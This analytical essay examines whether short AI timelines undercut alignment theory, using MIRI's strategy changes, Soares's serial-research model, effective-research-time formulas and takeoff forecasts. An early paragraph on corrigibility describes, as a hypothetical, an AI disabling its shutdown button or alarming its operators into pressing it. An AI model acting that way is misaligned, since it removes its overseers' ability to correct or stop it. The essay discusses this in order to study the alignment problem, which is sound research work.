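# How takeoff speed and crunch time affect the short-timelines argument against alignment theory

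## The short-timelines argument and the dates it treats as one

The short-timelines argument against alignment theory is that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will come too soon for slow theoretical research on AI safety to help. People who accept it usually conclude that researchers and donors should switch to work that produces results sooner, such as experiments on current models or campaigns for regulation. The best-documented case of an organisation acting on this argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent about two decades on the technical problem and then, from 2023, moved most of its effort to policy and public communication.

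The phrase "too soon" doesn't specify which date matters. New theory may stop being useful before or after transformative AI first exists, and the strength of the argument depends on which happens first and by how much.

### What alignment theory is

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on what it takes for an AI to pursue intended goals. Researchers do it largely without experiments on current models. In one part of it, agent foundations, they look for basic concepts and theorems about agents, goals, decisions and optimization. They study questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

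A typical question is whether an agent's goals can be specified so that it accepts correction, keeps the means of correction intact and still does useful work. Suppose an AI always takes the action with the highest expected score, and its makers have a button that shuts it down. If the AI expects a higher score from running than from being shut down, it does better by disabling the button. If the designers add a reward for shutdown that makes the shutdown score higher, it does better by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by alarming its operators. If they set the two scores equal, the AI has no reason to block the button, but it also has no reason to put any effort into keeping the button working or to fit one to the next AI it helps to design.

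Part of the answer requires proving theorems. Once someone has formally defined "accepts correction" and the kinds of agent under discussion, a mathematician can try to prove that such an agent exists or that none can. The rest is conceptual work, which involves choosing the right definitions, questions and assumptions. A definition can be wrong even if every theorem about it is true. For example, if a definition only rules out tampering with the shutdown button, an AI that never touches the button but talks its operators out of pressing it still meets the definition, and checking the proof would not reveal the problem. People find such gaps by thinking through cases, and it is hard to predict how long that takes.

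### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. Alignment theory needs longer than that to produce results anyone can use.
3. Theoretical work that comes too late is worthless.
4. So theory should yield to work that pays off sooner.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. It also needs three assumptions that people who use the argument seldom state:

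5. The deadline for theory is the date of arrival.
6. Research keeps its human pace until then.
7. Unfinished theory has no value.

In this report, the deadline is the date after which a new theoretical result can no longer change how people build or use the decisive AI systems. The claim that late work is worthless can therefore mean two things. If "late" means after the deadline, the claim is nearly true by definition. If "late" means after arrival, the claim is a substantial prediction that is true only if nothing people learn after arrival can still change what they build. Much of the argument's force comes from switching between these two meanings.

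The assumption that research moves at a human pace is, strictly speaking, already false, since researchers use AI every day. It is still unclear how much AI speeds up each kind of research, and whether it speeds up conceptual work or mostly helps with proofs and code. Unfinished theory, such as a half-proved theorem, may be useless to an engineer who has to ship a system next month, but Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has argued that AI systems doing research could finish it.

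The conclusion also depends on how theory compares with the alternatives. Short timelines hurt almost every way of reducing risk, including experiments and legislation, so it isn't enough to show that theory will probably be late. The alternative must be more likely to arrive on time and to make a difference if it does.

Dropping the unstated assumptions can strengthen or weaken the case for alignment theory. If the deadline comes after arrival, theorists have more time than the argument assumes. If it comes before arrival, they have less, and someone who accepts every other step should be more pessimistic about theory than the argument's supporters are.

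### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then came to think that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, said this research had "largely failed".

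*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), by the organisation's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the next change in strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first priority would be policy work toward an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Communications would support the policy work, and research would continue, probably at a lower priority than either. The research would still include technical alignment, but MIRI had grown more doubtful that such work would have "time to bear fruit" unless policy first gave researchers more time.

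That sentence is more guarded than the argument people often build on it. It is about technical alignment research in general, of which theory is one part. It is also conditional, so the reason for pessimism weakens if governments do buy time. Elsewhere, the update is much more pessimistic. MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that the field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It expected its own policy efforts to fail too, though it gave them slightly better odds than any other plan it knew of.

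According to a footnote, MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023 on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or around 2032, and a majority predicted under ten. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52. The poll is a poor guide to what the same people expect today, but it shows which timelines mattered most in MIRI's reasoning then. Nine years is not especially short, since it is nearly as long as the period between 2013, when agent foundations became MIRI's main focus, and the poll. In effect, the organisation judged that another decade of similar progress would not be enough.

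The order of events supports the same conclusion. Disappointment with the pace of research came first, and the newer models then made it worse. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year status update that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, because research there and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Harlan Stewart's summary for subscribers in the *April 2024 Newsletter* pairs the loss of hope that people will solve alignment in time with a relative gain in hope that governments might stop frontier development "for a very long time".

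People at MIRI disagreed with one another. According to another footnote to the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On that view, a few extra years would not make alignment theory worth attempting now. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, instead saw research as MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. If she was right, some theory could be useful to regulators well before it is complete.

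In June 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI's newsletter for that month attributed the departure to Soares and Yudkowsky's increasing pessimism about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". This applies the short-timelines argument explicitly to theory, though the newsletter does not specify which event ends the relevant timeframe. Readers challenged MIRI on this point. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that theorists should be ready for a window in which AI assists research. Another asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research that the pause was for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought its existence was a net benefit.

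Critics also dispute the premise that theory must be slow. In a reply to the strategy update, one reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried original lines of attack on alignment, many with similar assumptions, and thought a solution within ten years was possible. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they held the wrong concepts, and then Einstein's special relativity arrived in a single year. The reader also cited Newton and Darwin. These cases are less encouraging than they look, because the results were sudden mostly to other people. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about two decades after he had the main idea, and Einstein had puzzled over the behaviour of light since his teens. The point about numbers is harder to dismiss. If so few people have tried, their slow progress is weak evidence about how long a larger and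 more varied group would take.

MIRI has since moved further in the same direction. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, and mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" near the end. Of roughly $8 million in projected spending for 2026, it assigned about $2.3 million to research, a category that also includes most of its governance work. Theory at MIRI is not held back by a lack of money, since gifts that included $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

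MIRI's central demand is still a halt. Its governance team's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop dangerous advances in capability until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. In autumn 2026, MIRI's updates page featured a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance and a new channel for AI news. In November the organisation launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk, which rcc (2026) criticised in *rcc's Shortform* for never explaining what superintelligence is. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing account of its views, gives a deliberately wide range of dates. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off.

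### Four dates on one line

At least four dates matter to the argument, and "when AGI comes" can mean any of the first three.

- **Automation of AI research** is the date from which AI can do the work of AI researchers itself.
- **Arrival** is the date on which transformative AI first exists. In worked examples it is the date from which AI can do most research work itself, in any subject.
- **Superintelligence** is AI far beyond human ability.
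- **The deadline** is the last date on which a new theoretical result can still change how people build or use the decisive systems.

Takeoff is the transition from arrival to superintelligence. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months or less. Crunch time is the period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still correct its course. It may begin before arrival, because AI can greatly speed up research without doing most of it. Lock-in occurs when a choice about AI becomes impossible or too difficult to reverse. Deadlines usually result from lock-in. The deadline is similar to what the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the "point of no return", the date on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their remaining influence.

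The first three dates will probably come in the order given, though arrival could nearly coincide with the automation of AI research. The deadline could fall anywhere among them. The years below are invented, and only the deadline changes from row to row.

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at arrival | | automation of AI research | arrival, **deadline** | | superintelligence |
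| Deadline after arrival | | automation of AI research | arrival | **deadline** | superintelligence |
| Deadline before arrival | **deadline** | automation of AI research | arrival | | superintelligence |

The top row shows what the short-timelines argument assumes. In the middle row, the takeoff lasts four years, and for three of those years developers keep replacing their systems and people still decide how to train each new one. A theorem from 2033 can therefore influence the system of 2034. In the bottom row, the leading developers have settled by 2028 on one way of training and overseeing their models. They have built their tools, tests and legal commitments around it, and the systems that matter later are trained and overseen the same way. A result from 2029 may therefore change nothing, even if it is correct and widely read and transformative AI is still two years away.

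A research programme that will finish in 2033 is two years late in the top row and a year early in the middle one. A programme that will finish in 2030 is on time in the top row and two years late in the bottom one. Arrival is in 2031 in every row, so even a perfect forecast of arrival isn't enough to determine whether either programme is worth starting.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters usually predict when AI will gain a particular ability, not when the deadline will fall, and they do not all predict the same ability.

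Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives some of the earliest dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) separates two milestones. He expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated AI research would squeeze a great deal of progress into a single year. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

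Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI progress, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so Erdil sees an even chance that it is at least thirteen years away, despite the one-in-five chance of drastic change before 2029. On those numbers, a ten-year theoretical programme is more likely than not to finish before full automation, but it also runs a serious risk of being overtaken within about two years.

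Some of the disagreement is about what automating AI research would involve. In July, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). He noted that the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, but warned against treating this as the automation of research. Coding is only part of what staff at AI companies do, and it takes up less of their time as AI takes it over. Messier, longer tasks could lag behind by many years. He also reported that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest seems to be how much feedback a task provides, because developers can train a model hard on anything they can check automatically. Proofs are easy to check automatically but definitions are not, so AI could come to do most AI research while the conceptual part of alignment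 theory still moves at closer to a human pace.

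## Calculating how much research time theory has

How much a slower conceptual part would delay theory depends on whether its steps can be done in parallel. If a hundred people can each take a piece, starting late does little harm, but if each step depends on the one before, a field can run out of time even with plenty of researchers.

Nate Soares (2022) quantified this difference in *A note about differential technological development*. He was arguing against researchers who justify their work advancing AI capabilities by pointing to the alignment progress they make along the way.

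### Soares's serial and parallel model

Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares's more realistic version has 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run in parallel, but the work within each is serial, so adding people doesn't shorten it.

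With AGI 26 years away, all four chains finish with a year to spare. If someone's research completes all 900 years of parallel work but also brings AGI forward by two years, each chain stops at year 24. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence". The four missing person-years are the last year of each chain, and no amount of other work can replace them, so counting the 996 person-years completed out of 1,000 makes the trade look much better than it is.

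The conclusion depends on the short-timelines argument's assumptions that the deadline is the day AGI arrives and that a chain of research one year short of completion is worth nothing. Soares offered the figures as a toy example, and 26 years was not his forecast, since he notes in a footnote that "decades" would be longer than his median. He expected "a handful of years if we're lucky" of serial time after the first rudimentary AGI.

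As a rule of thumb, he says alignment research is easier to divide the closer it stays to observing how current systems behave, because many people can observe at once. His clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people studying the first artificial mind with good transparency tools. The most serial work, in his view, needs a theoretical understanding of minds and optimization, or just the right concepts for thinking about them, which is a fair description of agent foundations.

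Soares draws his reasons from the history of science. Some results seem to need one person who withdraws for years and rebuilds the concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows the existing tools well enough to understand the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. Soares thinks that if alignment has to go through this process three times, five years won't be enough however large the field becomes, and even 25 years would be fast.

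The idea predates these numbers. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that "friendly" AI needs more mathematics and insight than the unfriendly kind, which people can more easily piece together from many parts. Slower economic growth would therefore help by giving the serial work more years. But Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, appears to reject the claim in an interview cited by a reader of the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

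The history supports Soares only weakly. He picked famous cases, and nobody knows how long general relativity would have taken if twenty strong teams had competed to find it. David Hilbert came close to the final equations in 1915, within months of hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. But by then Einstein had spent about eight years finding the concepts, which is the part of the work Soares worries about.

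### Objections from readers

One reader objected that nobody knows in advance which work is serial, so people can't easily favour it, and that they may need parallel work to find out. For example, a hundred cheap experiments might show that two of the four chains lead nowhere. The reader concluded that people should give less extra weight to work that merely looks serial. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the model much less useful for deciding what to fund.

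Another reader asked whether building AGI also requires serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, only that research brings AGI closer, and capabilities research that can be done in parallel doesn't reduce the time left for alignment research. The reader suspected that Soares thinks AGI needs few further serial steps, if any.

Another objection was that all the examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering work is easy to divide among many people, as the pace of wartime technology shows. One reply was that engineering does divide well, but that large numbers of engineers become useful only once somebody has invented a framework for the problem, and that alignment doesn't have one yet.

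Another commenter said the argument works only if success requires a comprehensive theory. Rougher practical methods might be enough to align AI of about human ability, which could then help people work out how to align its successors. Whether this is possible depends on how slow the takeoff is. A different commenter thought the key variable was the length of this period, from when people understand the basic shape of AGI to when strong superintelligence appears, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. Somebody else replied that each doubling would probably do harm. In Soares's toy model, this period is zero.

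### A formula for effective research time

The formula below puts the period back in. It is this reference's own illustration, and Soares did not propose it. Effective research time, $E$, is the number of years of human-pace serial work that get done before the deadline:

$$E = \int_0^D m(t)\,dt$$

Here $D$ is the number of years until the deadline and $m(t)$ is the speed-up at time $t$, meaning how many times faster serial theoretical work goes with AI than with people alone. Each calendar year adds one year to the total research time when $m$ is 1, and 12 years when $m$ is 12.

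In the simplest case $m$ is 1 until arrival, $A$ years from now, and then keeps one constant value during a window of $w$ years between arrival and the deadline. This gives

$$E = A + m \cdot w$$

If the deadline comes before arrival, there is no window, so $E = D$. A chain finishes if $E$ is at least the chain's length.

In Soares's bad case, the chains take 25 years and arrival comes at year 24. If the deadline is the day of arrival, $E$ is 24 and every chain fails. If people instead have one month after arrival in which theory goes twelve times faster ($m = 12$), that month adds $12 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 1$ year. $E$ is then 25, the chains finish just in time, and the "death sentence" no longer applies. If the deadline falls two years before arrival, perhaps because developers have already committed to a method, $E$ is 22. The chains are then three years short, and the speed of later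 AI makes no difference.

Current forecasts put arrival much sooner than 24 years from now. If arrival is in 4 years, people complete 4 years of each chain and leave 21. Finishing the rest in a one-year window requires $m = 21$, and a five-year window requires $m = 4.2$. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed. If that whole period counted as the window, $m$ would have to be 14.

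With timelines this short, the exact arrival date matters less than people usually suppose. Moving arrival from year 4 to year 6 lowers the speed-up $m$ required in a one-year window from 21 to 19. Keeping arrival at year 4 but lengthening the window to two years lowers it from 21 to 10.5. An extra year before arrival adds one year of effective research time, while an extra year of window adds $m$ years.

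### Steps that stay at human pace

Using a single value of $m$ for every step overestimates the total speedup. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer design, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the total gain. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) applied this principle to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI research accelerates very quickly. In alignment theory, the steps that stay slow might be those where people decide whether a definition captures what they meant, or persuade each other that a whole approach was mistaken.

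If a share $h$ of the remaining $R$ years has to run at human pace, the calendar time needed is

$$hR + \frac{(1-h)R}{m}$$

If 21 years of serial work remain and a tenth of it must be done at human pace, that tenth alone takes 2.1 years, so a one-year window is too short at any speed-up. A five-year window leaves 2.9 years for the other 18.9 years of work, which requires a speed-up $m$ of about 6.5, compared with 4.2 if all the work could be sped up. The table gives the speed-up needed to finish the 21 years of work.

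| Window after arrival | No human-pace work | 5% at human pace | 10% at human pace | 20% at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 2 years | 10.5 | 21 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 years | 7 | 10.2 | 21 | impossible |
| 5 years | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 21 |

At a speed-up of 21, each additional 5% of the research that must be done at human pace adds a year to the window needed. A small share of human-pace work therefore matters a lot when the window is short, but fairly little when it is long.

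These figures assume that the slow steps still remain when AI arrives. If theorists could finish all 2.1 years of slow steps in the four years before arrival, the one-year window would again be long enough at $m = 21$. Theorists can't choose the order of steps in a strict chain, but real research programmes allow some choice.

The size of the human-pace share is a guess. Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, named human supervision as a likely limit, because supervisors are few and think at ordinary speed. He imagined a person having to judge whether one line introduces a security hole in an enormous program that AI researchers wrote in a programming language they invented. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models the human limit on AI research in general. In one case, AI becomes far more productive at the tasks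 it has taken over, but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, so people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

Newman's readers had a good answer to the Amdahl argument. The scenario defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that beats people at every research task, including whichever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. If such a researcher also runs 30 times faster than a person, it speeds up even the steps where it is no better than a human and extra labour doesn't help. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman conceded that he had misunderstood parts of the model, especially this definition, though he still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept.

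The reply works for steps that are slow because AI isn't yet good at them, but not for those that are slow because a person has to take them. For example, developers may not rely on a theory until their own staff understand it. A better AI can explain the theory more clearly, but the staff still need time to learn it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar worry that institutions' responses to advanced AI may not speed up along with AI progress.

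### Why more copies do not shorten a chain

Finnveden's estimate separates the number of AI researchers from the speed of each, which most talk of AI "doing a thousand years of research" mixes up. He assumed that a language model writes about 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and that 100 tokens, written in ten parallel streams of ten, replace one second of a human researcher's work. Each AI researcher then does five seconds of human work per second. Hardware runs all day and people work about eight hours, so the speed advantage triples to 15. With the computing power he assumed, each month would yield the work of 15,000 people over 15 months. He said he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens.

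If those researchers worked on the problem in Soares's model, the five-year pieces would take four months and occupy 180 of the 15,000. The chains, with 21 years left in each, would take almost 17 months and occupy four. Finnveden also considered an AI model trained with 1,000 times the computing power in a third of the time. Its developers could run 1.5 million researchers at the same speed, but the chains would still take almost 17 months. If the 100 tokens had to be produced one after another, each researcher would work at only 1.5 times human speed. The total amount of labour would be the same, but the chains would take 14 years.

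The same mistake is easy to make with a scenario that the research group Forethought put to five researchers at leading AI companies. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster, so cognitive labour increases 900-fold. The chains go at most 30 times faster, so 21 years of work would take a little over eight months. If 900 copies replaced each employee but thought at human speed, the chains would still take 21 years. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments is a likely bottleneck, which should hold back theory less than most AI research.

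Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the general reason. Duplicating a factory doubles the number of robots made, but duplicating a team's research produces no new ideas. Extra researchers help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. He notes that AI could also speed up research in other ways, above all if each AI becomes more intelligent and develops better "research taste", a sense of what is worth trying. Better thinking shortens a chain by skipping steps. For example, someone who finds the right definition on the third attempt instead of the thirtieth skips 27 attempts. In the formula, faster thinking and better thinking both raise $m$.

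Copies do help with some work that looks serial but is really a search. Suppose a theory needs five definitions in a row, each with four plausible candidates of which one works, and testing a candidate takes a year. One researcher who tests them in turn needs an average of two and a half years per definition, or 12.5 years for all five. Four researchers who test all the candidates at once need five years, and adding a fifth researcher would not shorten that.

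Readers debated a similar question in *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*. One proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. Another replied that this meant running many serial projects side by side and hoping that one succeeds. The reply is correct when each step depends on the one before, but if much of a theorist's time goes into failed approaches, having many teams would also bring the first success sooner.

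For that to work with AI, the copies have to try different things. Trammell points out that instances of one model share their biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This also bears on Soares's point about generations. Developers can train a new model in months, so a new generation of AI researchers needn't take 25 years to grow up, but it's much less clear whether that generation would see the problem in a new way.

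For work that is neither purely sequential nor perfectly divisible, economists often assume that progress grows with the number of researchers raised to some power $\lambda$. Doubling the researchers doubles progress if $\lambda = 1$ and has no effect if $\lambda = 0$. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda = 0.75$, so doubling the researchers multiplies progress by about 1.7. It also notes that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could take the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder and harder to divide. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) assumes a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.3 for an AI company that goes from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, so having 50 times the staff multiplies progress by about 3.2. Its best guess is that this company would progress about 20 times faster if each AI also worked 50 times faster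 than a person and matched the world's best researchers. The overall speedup is smaller than the 50-fold gain in thinking speed because the company's total computing power stays the same.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs dates that nobody knows, and putting in averages can mislead. If arrival is equally likely to be 4 or 40 years away, a 25-year chain has a 50% chance of finishing in time, even with no window. But using the average of 22 years suggests that it will fail. The formula also counts a theory as useful as soon as it is complete, although engineers would need time to apply it.

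The sum $A + m \cdot w$ also leaves out any effect the human years have on the AI years. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative one, in which people direct AI researchers and judge their work, so people who understand the subject better get more out of them. Work before arrival would then raise $m$ as well as adding its own years. With arrival in 4 years and a one-year window, human work that raised $m$ from 10 to 15 would add five years to the total, more than the four it adds directly. One reader doubted that human understanding would stay the bottleneck for long, and thought better methods for overseeing AI would help more.

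The most serious omission is that $m$ and $w$ are not independent. The AI that speeds up theory also speeds up the research that ends the window. Finnveden expected superintelligence to be only years or months away by the time AI could make alignment research more than three times faster, unless people deliberately slowed down. Suppose that getting from arrival to the deadline takes $K$ years of capabilities research at human pace, and that AI makes this research $c$ times faster. The window is then $K/c$ years long, and theory gets

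$$m \cdot \frac{K}{c} = K \cdot \frac{m}{c}$$

years of work out of it. If $K$ is 10 and AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, theory gets ten years, whether the window lasts two years at a speed-up of 5 or ten weeks at a speed-up of 50. If theory speeds up half as much, it gets five. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests one reason to expect a ratio below one, which is that safety is harder to measure than capabilities and so may be harder to accelerate. To finish the 21 years that remain in Soares's chains when arrival is 4 years away, AI would have to speed up theory 2.1 times as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

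## How long the takeoff could last and what that changes for theory

The window between arrival and the deadline can hardly last longer than the takeoff, because people are unlikely to keep redesigning AI once it is far more capable than they are. Forecasts of the takeoff range from days to decades, partly because people disagree and partly because they use "slow" in two ways.

### Slow compared with what

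Suppose that in a fast takeoff, AI can do most research work from 2031 and superintelligence follows in 2032. Someone who expects a slower takeoff may mean that superintelligence will come in 2035 instead, which gives three more years before it arrives. Someone else may mean that AI will be able to do most research work from 2028 and superintelligence will still come in 2032. In that case AI starts to matter earlier, but there is no extra time before superintelligence.

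The table shows the effective research time the formula gives for these invented dates, counted from the start of 2027 with superintelligence as the deadline.

| | Arrival | Superintelligence | Research time if AI makes theory 5 times faster | Research time if AI doesn't speed theory up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 2031 | 2032 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Slow takeoff, same arrival | 2031 | 2035 | 24 years | 8 years |
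| Slow takeoff, same superintelligence | 2028 | 2032 | 21 years | 5 years |

The last row is a problem for the short-timelines argument. Arrival comes three years sooner than in the first row, but theory gets more than twice as much research time, because three years at human pace are replaced by three years at five times that pace. The gain disappears if AI can't help with theory.

Christiano used the second meaning in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky called this disingenuous in a later discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable isn't fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further from today. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes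 nearly the opposite complaint, that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and a smooth takeoff could well end at an earlier date.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), avoids the problem by fixing the start date. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by mid-2028 and describes two views of what follows. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, then produces centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines that build the chips and the factories, so it takes longer to get going, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra also warns that people with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which leads them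 to start counting early and overestimate how long the takeoff will last.

Forecasters disagree about whether an early arrival tends to go with a long takeoff or a short one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that slow takeoffs are more likely if timelines are short, and that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some time before takeoff for more time during it. Cotra thinks that slower takeoffs probably go with later arrival. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model by the group behind *AI 2027*, has the same correlation built into it, partly because whatever makes AI good at research early also makes it improve quickly afterwards. Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't convinced. He suspects that if arrival is late, so much computing power will have accumulated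 that the takeoff will be extremely fast. If Cotra and the model are right, short timelines give theorists both fewer years before arrival and a shorter window after it.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky expected different takeoffs

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff mainly because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one would already transform the economy. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

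Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to a gradual takeoff, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no advanced technology. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas people who design AI are, so AI's usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

Yudkowsky accepted that there are always precursors but denied that they have a proportionate effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it produces 1.001, although the two are almost identical in their engineering. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the difference between chimpanzees and humans shows that a small change in design can bring ability in a huge range of new subjects.

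He also thought economic growth was the wrong measure of takeoff. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doubling world output in four years, however capable it was, so growth would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. This objection barely weakens the case for theory, because theorists need AI that can do research in an office, and that could exist for years before anyone lets AI build houses.

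Theory would suffer if Yudkowsky is right about the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement, which he put at perhaps a month or even an hour. With a gap that short, the window is close to zero and the deadline is the day of arrival, as the short-timelines argument assumes, so someone who held this view would have good reason to find the argument convincing.

Events have since favoured Christiano's view of the period before arrival. By the end of 2025, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI had begun to speed up their work. By the middle of 2026 the effect seemed larger, although the companies still needed their human programmers. So AI has been mediocre at improving AI for much longer than a month. This is weaker evidence about the final stage, because Yudkowsky expected people to find precursors in hindsight, and his neutron example is about what happens after the loop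 begins to sustain itself.

### How Davidson and Houlden estimate the speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from analogies. Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden tried to quantify the same feedback loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the same scenario as Forethought's interviews, in which AI fully automates AI research and does 900 times as much thinking as the people it replaces. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. Better software makes the AI better at research, and the AI then improves the software further.

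Davidson and Houlden first need to estimate the initial speed-up. Nine hundred times as much thinking doesn't make progress 900 times faster, because researchers get in each other's way and have to share the same computers for their experiments. In a simple economic model of research, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and having each think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume software has recently doubled in quality every three months, so at the median speed-up it would double about every 11 days.

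The second quantity, the returns to research ($r$), determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of the software produces more than enough extra research to achieve the next, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve.

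Their estimate of $r$ starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8, because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments stays constant, to 1.7 because there is no new, larger hardware to try ideas on, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time AI research is automated. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

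The length of each doubling relative to the one before is

$$\frac{T_{i+1}}{T_i} = 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

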